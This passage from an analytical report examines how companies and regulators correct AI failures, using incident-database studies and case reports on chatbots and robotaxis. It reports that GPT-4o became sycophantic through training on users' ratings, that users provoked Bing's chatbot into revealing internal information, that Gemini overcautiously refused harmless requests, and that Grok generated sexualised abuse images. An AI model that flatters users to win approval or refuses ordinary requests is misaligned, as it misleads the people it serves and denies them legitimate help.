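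The method also introduces errors. In an entry about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his sons, the language model recorded that a system had been restricted, but the article was referring to Apple's suspension of an unrelated tool for summarising news. Popchanovska and colleagues had a second language model check 375 of the listed actions against the articles, and it classified 87% of them as faithful. Most of the errors came from leaving out words such as "reportedly" or "plans to", which makes responses look firmer than they were.

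How often companies respond to AI failures depends heavily on what counts as a response. In the AI Incident Database, Richards and colleagues found tagged responses for 5% of incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues found at least one reported action for about 95% of the entries in a later version of the same database. The 5% figure depends on incomplete tagging meant to capture official statements, while the 95% figure includes lawsuits, investigations and promises by anyone, and neither measures how many failures stopped.

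### Why some campaigns succeed

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines why one company withdraws a harmful system and another keeps it, which percentages cannot explain. It compares 40 campaigns to get rid of an algorithm, found through incident databases, research papers, web searches and experts' suggestions, and reconstructs a timeline for each. In 24 of the 40, an organisation abandoned the algorithm in at least one place where it was in use or under development.

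Of the campaigns Johnson and colleagues studied, 60% succeeded, while Xiao and colleagues found a discontinued product in only 4.4% of incidents. The difference comes mostly from the choice of cases. Johnson and colleagues picked well-documented campaigns from many fields and stopped adding cases when new ones revealed no new themes, so their 60% is not an estimate of how often campaigns succeed. The study is useful for its comparison of quick, slow and unsuccessful campaigns, from which they drew seven factors.

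Companies abandoned consumer products faster than organisations abandoned systems they used on other people. When Twitter users suspected that the site's image-cropping algorithm tended to cut out Black people, they could test it by posting pictures. Twitter acknowledged the problem at once and eventually stopped using the algorithm. In Pittsburgh, a programme that predicted where crime would happen ran for more than a year and a half before residents learned of it from a research paper. People who do not know that a system is judging them cannot complain about it, and those who find out usually cannot switch to another (S in the repair condition is close to zero).

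Johnson and colleagues found that complaints companies settled in private were less likely than public ones to get a system fixed or abandoned, though they may have missed private settlements that worked, because these leave few records. Oregon's child welfare agency had spent four years on a program to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The Associated Press then published a story about similar programs and racial bias, a US senator asked the agency questions, and within about two weeks of the story the agency decided to stop the program. Zoom responded to complaints that its virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin only after one of them went viral. It then invited the complaint's writer to a private call, which convinced the writer that Zoom was serious, but the public never learned what the company had promised.

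A system that other work depends on is much harder to switch off than a stand-alone chatbot. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, would receive. It cut many people's hours severely, and nobody in the state could explain to one of them why. When a court ruled against the algorithm, officials had to rush to create a new process and train people to do the assessments. In the repair condition, dependence raises C, the cost of the fix. Johnson and colleagues recommend that organisations plan and budget for a way to work without an algorithm before they start to rely on it.

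In some cases R, the revenue from the harmful behaviour, is the reason the deployer buys the system. Johnson and colleagues cite complaints that leasing agents had "too much empathy" to raise rents, which made software that recommended higher rents attractive to landlords. Making such software more accurate would not help the tenants.

Early public notice led some organisations to drop an algorithm before it could hurt anyone. Missouri, for example, published its proposed rules for home care, and outside researchers found that the rules would severely cut care for a large group of residents.

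Audits were very effective when outsiders could carry them out. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers got home-care nurses to fill in the proposed assessment for 1,200 patients. In Jordan, the government would not say which measures of poverty its algorithm used to distribute cash assistance, so Human Rights Watch had to interview residents about their experiences. The algorithm was still in use when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

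Most organisations that abandoned an algorithm did so by choice. Courts could force the others to, but this took years. Lawyers for people with disabilities in Idaho spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of work before securing a settlement over an algorithm that had cut care budgets. A new law banning a particular use can work much faster, if politicians are willing to pass one.

These factors tend to occur together. A consumer chatbot has users who know about it, is easy to test, attracts journalists and can usually be switched off without disrupting anything else. An algorithm that a government uses to allocate benefits often has none of these. With 40 hand-picked cases, we cannot tell which factor matters most, or whether publicity would have been enough in Arkansas if the state had depended less on its algorithm. Johnson and colleagues also relied on public documents, and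 organisations may have had private reasons for dropping a system, such as its cost.

### Reincarnation

Johnson and colleagues use the term "reincarnation" for the way an abandoned algorithm can continue under another name or with another customer. Their main example is PredPol, a program that predicted where crimes were likely so that police could patrol there. It began as a research project involving a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Los Angeles police used it for years. Leaked data later showed that its predictions disproportionately targeted Black, brown and poor neighbourhoods.

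The Los Angeles police and other forces, including Palo Alto's, eventually stopped using PredPol. But public records requests showed that the company still had contracts with dozens of American cities, many of which had never disclosed them. The company changed its name to Geolitica and replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with "Data-Driven Community Policing". In 2023, SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property. SoundThinking was still maintaining versions of the prediction software when Johnson and colleagues published their study.

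Johnson and colleagues count PredPol among the 24 abandoned algorithms because at least one city gave it up. "Abandoned" may be a fair description for people in Los Angeles, but nothing changed for people in cities that kept their contracts. A database that treats each city's decision as a separate incident could record several corrections while the same product kept failing elsewhere.

The developer often has little reason to change such a product. After the courts ruled against the home-care algorithm in Arkansas, the state paid a $460,000 settlement to three people whose care it had cut. InterRAI, which developed the algorithm, paid nothing. A deployer that loses money may stop using a system, but unless the developer also loses money or customers, it can keep supplying the same system to others.

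Abandoning an algorithm also seldom undid the harm that had already happened. As far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, most organisations did not revisit the decisions they had made with it. One exception was the UK's exam boards, which in 2020 withdrew the grades an algorithm had assigned and used teachers' assessments instead.

### Which way the figures are wrong

All four studies share the biases of news coverage. The most important, as with a list of famous fixes, is that some failures never appear. Slow or hidden failures are less likely to get into a database and probably less likely to get fixed, which makes the correction rate in the databases higher than the rate across all failures. Large companies and English-speaking countries are also overrepresented, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents. That may also raise the rate, since large companies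 have more engineers to make fixes and more journalists watching them.

Incident databases understate how often reported failures lead to change, because a company may retrain a model or add a filter without telling anyone. Companies may keep good records of these changes, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot study incident reports that developers keep to themselves.

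Limited follow-up can make the measured correction rate too low or too high. An article from the first week will leave out a repair that takes six months, which lowers the rate. It will also leave out broken promises and failed fixes, which raises it. Underestimation probably matters more for design changes, because they take time, and overestimation for announcements.

A hypothetical example shows how far the correction rate in an incident database can be from the true rate. Suppose a database contains 100 failures, and news stories report corrections for 23 of them. Five of those corrections never happened, but companies quietly fixed another 15 failures, so the true rate for the database is 33%, higher than the reported 23%. Suppose also that 900 failures outside the database got no news coverage, and companies fixed only 10% of them. The rate across all 1,000 failures is then about 12%,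 roughly half the reported rate.

News coverage is an especially poor guide to whether a failure keeps happening. A chatbot inventing a legal case made news at first, but it stops being newsworthy after it has happened hundreds of times. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that journalists may be reporting a smaller share of incidents as AI becomes routine. A recurring failure can therefore disappear from the databases and may look as if it has been fixed.

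New reporting laws will help only a little. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but does not require the authorities to combine or publish the reports. California's law covers only a handful of developers and the most extreme events, and it also does not require public disclosure. As of May 2026, no other law in force anywhere specifically required companies to report AI incidents. Researchers could learn more from existing databases by testing whether the systems in a random sample of old incidents still fail. That would be slow and sometimes impossible, since many systems are closed to outsiders, but even a hundred retests would show how often a reported fix had stopped the failure.

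## Case reports: chatbot failures and how fast they were fixed

Incident databases show whether somebody responded to a failure, but they rarely show what the company changed or what it would have lost by waiting. Detailed accounts of single cases sometimes do. In each of the seven cases below, a chatbot failed in public or at least embarrassed the organisation running it.

| Case | Behaviour appeared | First change | What changed |
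|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay | March 2016 | By 25 March | Microsoft withdrew it |
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot | February 2023 | 17 February | Microsoft capped the length of conversations |
| Google's Gemini, pictures of people | February 2024 | 22 February | Google paused the feature and relaunched it from August |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | 27 April | OpenAI changed the instructions, then restored the old version |
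| Grok's antisemitic posts | 8 July 2025 | Within about 16 hours | xAI removed some code and froze the public account |
| Grok's sexualised images | Late December 2025 | Around 9 January 2026 | X limited the tool to paying users, then blocked some requests |
| America.gov's chatbot | 29 September 2026 | 30 September | The chatbot stopped answering some questions, for unknown reasons |

These seven failures are all famous, so they can't be used to estimate how often chatbots fail or how often firms correct them. Case reports are also weak evidence about why firms make corrections. When a firm changes its system, users, reporters, politicians and its own staff may all be complaining at once, and outsiders can seldom tell which complaints led to the change. The firm knows more, but it has a reason to prefer explanations that make it look careful.

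### A withdrawal, a cap and a pause

Tay was an experimental chatbot that talked to people on Twitter, and users soon got it to post offensive messages. It had tweeted more than 96,000 times when Microsoft suspended its account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. On 25 March 2016 Microsoft confirmed that it had taken Tay offline. It apologised but blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". Tay had no paying customers, so Microsoft gave up very little by switching it off. The quick withdrawal did not show that Microsoft knew how to build a public chatbot that wouldn't post offensive messages.

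Microsoft could not abandon its next well-known failure so easily. In February 2023 it previewed a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, which it was promoting as a new way to search the web. After about a week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71% of users had given the AI answers a thumbs-up. It also acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft thought most people would never see this behavior.

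OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) recounts how researchers and journalists got the Bing chatbot to become "emotional" and reveal internal information. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 a day, a turn being one question and one reply. The limits ended conversations long before the point where Microsoft had seen trouble, but left the model as easy to provoke as before.

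Users complained about Microsoft's fix, a cap of five turns per conversation, even though the company's usage figures suggested it would affect few of them. Microsoft said that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, but the 1% figure is little help in estimating how many people wanted to ask a sixth question. Within days, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 a day, with plans for 100 a day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

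A year later, Microsoft was investigating new reports of bizarre, disturbing and sometimes harmful replies from Copilot, the successor to Bing's chatbot (Davalos and Bass, 2024, *Chatbots keep going rogue*). The same kind of failure had recurred, although the product had changed and the cause may have been different.

Google paused Gemini's images of people on 22 February 2024, in the same week that inaccurate ones went viral, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. The next day, three weeks after the feature's launch, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had wanted to avoid an older failure, in which a request for football players would always produce players of one ethnicity, so it tried to make the generator show a range of people. It had not allowed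 for requests where a range made no sense, such as those about particular historical settings. The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

Google paused the feature within days but took six months to replace it. Google's *New in Gemini* announced in August 2024 that pictures of people would return with a new image model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users and in English. 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reports that free users had to wait longer. A study of response times could record the correction as taking less than a week or half a year, depending on whether it counted the pause or the new version. During the pause, customers could not generate ordinary pictures of people either.

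### How OpenAI released a flattering model

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was far too flattering, sometimes dangerously so. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

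A week later OpenAI published an unusually full account of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using memory, fresher data, and a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This fits the experiments in which training on ratings taught models to please people. It is still OpenAI's early assessment, and nobody outside the company could test it by retraining the model without the ratings.

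OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- Safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, although the company had research under way on related problems.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version so that OpenAI could compare their ratings and usage with other people's. They seemed to like it.
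- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval. It chose the users' approval, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was badly suited to catching this failure because it counted thumbs-ups, which the new training had also rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would therefore do well on the test. The expert testers were more useful because they judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI wanted, not only whether they enjoyed talking to it, but they had no number to compare with the test results.

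The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before every conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users got a partial correction about two days after the full release and a complete rollback after about four.

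Several things made this easy to fix. Anyone could post a screenshot of a ridiculous compliment, so q, the chance of being noticed and traced, was close to one. The fix cost little because the old version still existed. The revenue from the failure is harder to judge. If people liked the new version as much as the A/B test suggested, OpenAI may have lost some use by withdrawing it, but it did not publish the test's figures, so we cannot tell how much. Still, OpenAI withdrew a model that its test users had liked, which is evidence against the view that companies always follow their usage figures.

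### What the rollback left in place

Restoring the old version removed the sudden increase in flattery, but not whatever sycophancy GPT-4o had before the update. OpenAI said it had been discussing this risk in the model "for a while". Concern continued into July 2025, when a newspaper article about people whom ChatGPT's answers had sent "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) to compare the company's statements on sycophancy with its actions.

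*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI later described GPT-5, the next main model, as better than GPT-4o at reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". OpenAI was presumably comparing GPT-5 with the version of GPT-4o in use since the rollback, so it evidently thought that version still had a related problem. A member of its technical staff wrote more bluntly in November 2025 that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon".

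OpenAI also promised to change how it trains and tests models. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when A/B results were good, and give more weight to expert testers. It planned to let some volunteers try new versions early and to explain even small updates. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had admitted relying too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

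These promises address the causes better than the rollback did. A sycophancy test would have measured what worried the expert testers, and it is harder to earn long-term satisfaction through flattery than to earn a thumbs-up. But OpenAI did not promise to stop training on users' ratings, and a company can only weight long-term satisfaction if it finds a good way to measure it. Someone who returns every day for a year, for example, may be well served or dependent. Outsiders could check the rollback by using ChatGPT, but they could not see how OpenAI weighted its training rewards or whether a sycophancy test ever blocked a release.

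### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that the older models disappeared from an account once it had GPT-5, with "no deprecation period at all". Many users were distraught. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) recounts that one student told Altman the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". A day after the launch, Altman said that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers, and by 12 August every paying user could select it again.

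Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o during nine days that month. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, for instance as a friend or companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, nearly four posts each, so they reflect the feelings of committed protesters and don't measure how common those feelings were. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, in which users often defended the value of a relationship built up over a long time and disputed whether newer models were adequate replacements.

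Some users missed GPT-4o for reasons other than flattery. They had learned to use it well for creative work and thought GPT-5 was worse at it. For others, the warmth that made the model pleasant may have been hard to separate from its readiness to agree. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study comparing GPT-4o with its successors, cites a researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. If so, this kind of failure becomes more expensive to correct the longer it lasts. As users grow attached, they may cancel their subscriptions if it is corrected, so R, the revenue from the failure, rises.

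Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much that revenue was. Wu cites estimates that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, but nobody could have become attached to the model by then.

OpenAI next reduced the risk without changing or withdrawing GPT-4o. In September 2025 it began to route some sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had selected. A subscriber who chose GPT-4o could therefore be switched to another model partway through a conversation about a divorce. This kept GPT-4o out of some of the conversations where flattery could do the most harm, but it also angered some of the protesters, who had paid to choose their model.

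On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This gave users 15 days' notice, after Altman had promised "plenty of notice" the previous August. OpenAI said that user feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let people adjust the model's warmth. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. With the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025, that would be half a million people. The percentage would understate GPT-4o's popularity among subscribers if OpenAI's total included free users, who could not choose it.

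The protests resumed. During a live podcast with Altman that February, a host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat, according to Fortune (2026), and Altman said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept". This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. Business customers kept GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that developers could still use it in their own products. Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI stopped offering developers the version that tracked the one in ChatGPT, but kept a version from November 2024.

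The worst flattery lasted about four days, while the model that OpenAI itself associated with unhealthy reliance stayed in ChatGPT for more than nine months after the rollback. OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because few people still used it and newer models had the qualities those users liked. Companies retire old models anyway, and OpenAI retired several others on the same day, so the retirement should not be described simply as a slow correction of sycophancy. The protests of August 2025 probably delayed it, but we cannot tell whether worries about sycophancy hastened it.

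### Two failures of Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly to posts on Musk's social network, X. On 8 July 2025, a few days after Musk had praised an update to it, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). xAI said outdated code in an update had made Grok repeat views from other people's posts on X, including extremist ones. Musk had already offered a different explanation, that Grok was too eager to please its users, and both explanations may be partly right.

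The faulty code behind Grok's antisemitic posts was live for 16 hours before xAI removed it, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The company also froze Grok's public account that evening, although people could still talk to the chatbot privately. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that xAI deleted some of the posts and changed Grok's published instructions. xAI apologized at the end of the week. The posts embarrassed the company around the world and earned it little or nothing, so it had a strong incentive to stop them.

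X's response was slower when users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Users needed only an ordinary photograph and a short request, and Grok published the result on X, where the person in the picture might see it. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. According to Computer Weekly, it found that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of these people appeared to be women. Some victims were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate of 23,000 or more sexual abuse images of children.

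The main events followed over the next two weeks:

- **Start of January 2026.** X put the responsibility on the people who asked for illegal images, in a statement that Cress and McMahon (2026), in *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*, quote.
- **5 January.** The British communications regulator contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users (Ofcom (2026)).
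- **7 January.** Grok was still producing such images, as Jaruszewski (2026), in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*, reported.
- **Around 9 January.** X limited Grok's image tool to paying subscribers.
- **12 January.** Ofcom opened a formal investigation. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok by about this time.
- **14 January.** Grok was reportedly refusing requests to undress people, from both free and paying users (Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2026), in *Grok chatbot hosted on X platform said to be rejecting deepfake requests*).
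- **By the morning of 15 January.** X announced that it had blocked such edits.

Limiting the tool to subscribers was a strange way to deal with images that may have been illegal. The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* reports that the British prime minister's office said the change made creating them "a premium service". X had some justification, because it could verify who its subscribers were, and people who can be identified may be less willing to break the law. The limit must also have reduced the number of images. But anyone willing to pay could still make them, and X would collect the subscription fee. Under the repair condition, X reduced some of the harm while protecting, and perhaps increasing, R.

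X announced stricter limits in mid-January. The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use* reports that Grok's public account would stop editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users worldwide. X would block users from generating new images of real people in underwear or bikinis only in countries where this was illegal. Subscribers could otherwise continue to create and edit images.

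In the hours before that announcement, X's owner, Musk, did not seem to see a failure. On 14 January he wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. He said Grok created images only when users asked and would refuse anything illegal (Taylor Wessing (2026)). If somebody tricked it, he added, "we fix the bug immediately". Users did ask for the images, but X ran the tool that made and published them, and X could block the requests.

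X could have stopped the harm by pausing Grok's image tool for everyone on the day it restricted free users. Google had stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people within days, over images that were mostly just embarrassing, and kept the feature off for six months. X might say that this problem was harder to fix than the antisemitic posts. Teaching a system to refuse harmful edits while allowing a holiday photograph is harder than removing faulty code, but X did not have to solve that problem before pausing the tool.

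A better explanation is that the people in the photographs were not using the tool. Some Grok users wanted these images, and some were willing to pay for a service that could make them. The people harmed could complain, but many were not paying customers, so S, the loss in sales, was small. The case also shows that a high q is not enough, because X first blamed its users and charged for access even though everyone could see what Grok was doing.

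Regulators probably sped up the change. X restricted the tool around Ofcom's deadline and blocked the edits two or three days after Ofcom opened its investigation. That investigation could lead to a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The timing alone is weak evidence, because public anger, the bans in Asia and plans for new British laws all came in the same fortnight. The geographical limits are stronger evidence, because X blocked certain images only where they are illegal, so it was evidently paying attention to the law. But the law cannot fully explain why X blocked the edits worldwide, so bad publicity may have mattered more in that decision.

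If regulators influenced X, they did so through the threat of a penalty. Ofcom welcomed X's changes on 15 January but continued its investigation, and was still issuing updates on it nine months later, on 14 October. In February, Ofcom set out the limits of its powers over AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act. British ministers had already acknowledged that the act did not cover all chatbots, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*.

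The European Commission opened its own investigation, and an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed the ban or only had to enforce its existing rules, which already require large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create.

### The America.gov chatbot

The US government's chatbot changed faster than most of the others, but it is not clear that it had failed. President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 to make government information and services easier to find. That day, somebody asked its chatbot about widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election, which Trump wrongly claims to have won. It replied that official assessments had not found enough fraud to change the outcome. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that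 opposition politicians gleefully shared such answers.

On 30 September the chatbot answered the same question by saying it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections". It still contradicted President Trump on other subjects. Asked about his claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever, it said official price records did not support this.

We don't know the reason for the change. Officials may have told the chatbot to avoid the election, or somebody may have added a general rule against political topics without thinking of Trump. The change may also have been chance, since the same model can answer the same question differently on different days. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate and reliable information. The inflation answer makes it unlikely that the chatbot was told never to contradict the president, but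 it is what we would expect if someone had patched the answers that had attracted attention.

Whatever the reason, the change would have suited the administration better than the public. The first answer was accurate and drew on government records, as the site was meant to. It embarrassed the deployer but harmed no user, so it was not a failure in the sense used here. If officials did order the change, they removed the embarrassment in about a day and made the chatbot less useful. That would look like a better correction than OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o if judged only by speed.

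## Crash investigations and recalls: driving systems

A company that runs a chatbot largely decides how much the public learns about its failures, but companies that run self-driving cars in the United States have less choice. They must report crashes to the government, and officials can demand their records and take their cars off the road. A crash also does physical harm at a known time and place, usually in view of the car's own cameras. If companies reliably correct any AI failures, we would expect driving failures to be among them.

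### Who investigates

Since 2021, the federal car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA, Waymo told the regulator that day and filed its formal report five days later. The rule does not cover near misses, so a robotaxi that breaks the law without hitting anyone may never appear in the crash records.

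American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates if it suspects a defect. It can force a recall, but companies usually file one themselves once an investigation is under way. In a recall, the company formally reports a safety defect and how it plans to fix it. A robotaxi company can fix its whole fleet remotely by sending new software, without bringing the cars to a garage, and may have done so weeks before it files the papers. If NHTSA doubts that a fix worked, it can open a "recall query", which may lead it to demand another recall.

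The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes of crashes and recommends changes, but it cannot enforce them. Its investigations are thorough and slow. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects a typical final report to take 12 to 24 months. State agencies can act much faster. In California, a robotaxi company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can suspend those permits immediately.

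### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Aleksandar Bauranov describes what followed in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Issues in Science and Technology, summer 2026). The robotaxi braked but could not avoid running her over. Its software did not detect her underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise then filed a crash report that left out the dragging.

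A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to show regulators a video of the whole crash, but that connection problems interrupted the video and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

| Date | Consequence for Cruise | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The DMV suspended its driverless permits | Danger to the public, and misrepresenting safety information |
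| November 2023 | It recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision | The crash |
| June 2024 | It agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities commission | Withholding information |
| September 2024 | It agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | It agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine | A false report to NHTSA |

The fines, all for concealment, totaled about $2.1 million. Cruise reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million in compensation for the crash. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer run its driverless service in its home state, and it soon stopped driverless operations everywhere. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the business when it stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. It blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash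 and the concealment may not fully explain the closure.

The DMV cited both the danger and the misrepresentation when it suspended Cruise's permits, and we can't tell whether either would have been enough alone. It acted three weeks after the crash, once it knew about the dragging. That timing fits anger at being misled, but it also fits concern about safety, since the DMV couldn't judge how dangerous the car was until it knew what the car had done. Narayanan and Kapoor treat Cruise's fall as evidence that companies with poor safety lose their market, but it is at least as good evidence that a company can lose its market by hiding a failure from the agency that licenses it.

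### Waymo and the school buses

In September 2025, somebody in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm (a folding stop sign) was out, so other drivers had to wait. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports Waymo's explanation that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

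Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new software, a car waiting for a school bus was sometimes wrongly classified as being in the way and drove on to clear the road, which endangered children. The design had not caused this problem before the update.

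Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company sent an update to every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The rollout was complete eight weeks after the first known case, compared with about 17 months for Epic's sepsis program. The update repaired the fault by stopping the cars from prioritizing getting out of the way over waiting for a school bus.

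The public pressure came mainly from Austin, Texas. The city's school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. By late November the district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils travel to and from school. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it would do so, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on a recall eight days later but would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). When it filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, every car had already been running the fix for more than three weeks, so the filing put the defect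 on record but did not change how the cars drove.

The violations continued, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a stopped school bus in Austin. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

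The NTSB has not determined the cause, but this does not look like the fault Waymo had fixed. The car stopped correctly, and a person gave it the wrong answer. The same dangerous behaviour can have several causes, so a company can fix one and still see the failure recur.

Austin had counted 23 violations by 23 January, when the NTSB opened its investigation (Education Week, 2026). There was another on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

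The fix may still have made a difference. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix could have covered most of a school year. If there were ten violations in those two months and fifteen in the next seven months of school, most would have happened after the fix even though the monthly rate fell from five to about two. Austin's own count suggests a similar drop, with 19 violations by late November and only four more in the next two months.

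But most violations in Austin's count came before the fix, while most in NHTSA's came after it. NHTSA may have counted many incidents that happened in other cities or led to no citation. Outsiders cannot check, because NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. If so, the failure may have become rare or stopped, at least where buses have cameras. More than a year after the fix, NHTSA is still trying to find out whether it was adequate.

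### Freeways and parking tickets

Another Waymo failure recurred after a recall in 2026. Starting in early April, Waymo cars in California and Arizona drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones more than a dozen times. The company paused freeway driving in several cities in May and recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones*, 2026). In early November, three of its cars entered an active construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to get past police blocking a freeway.

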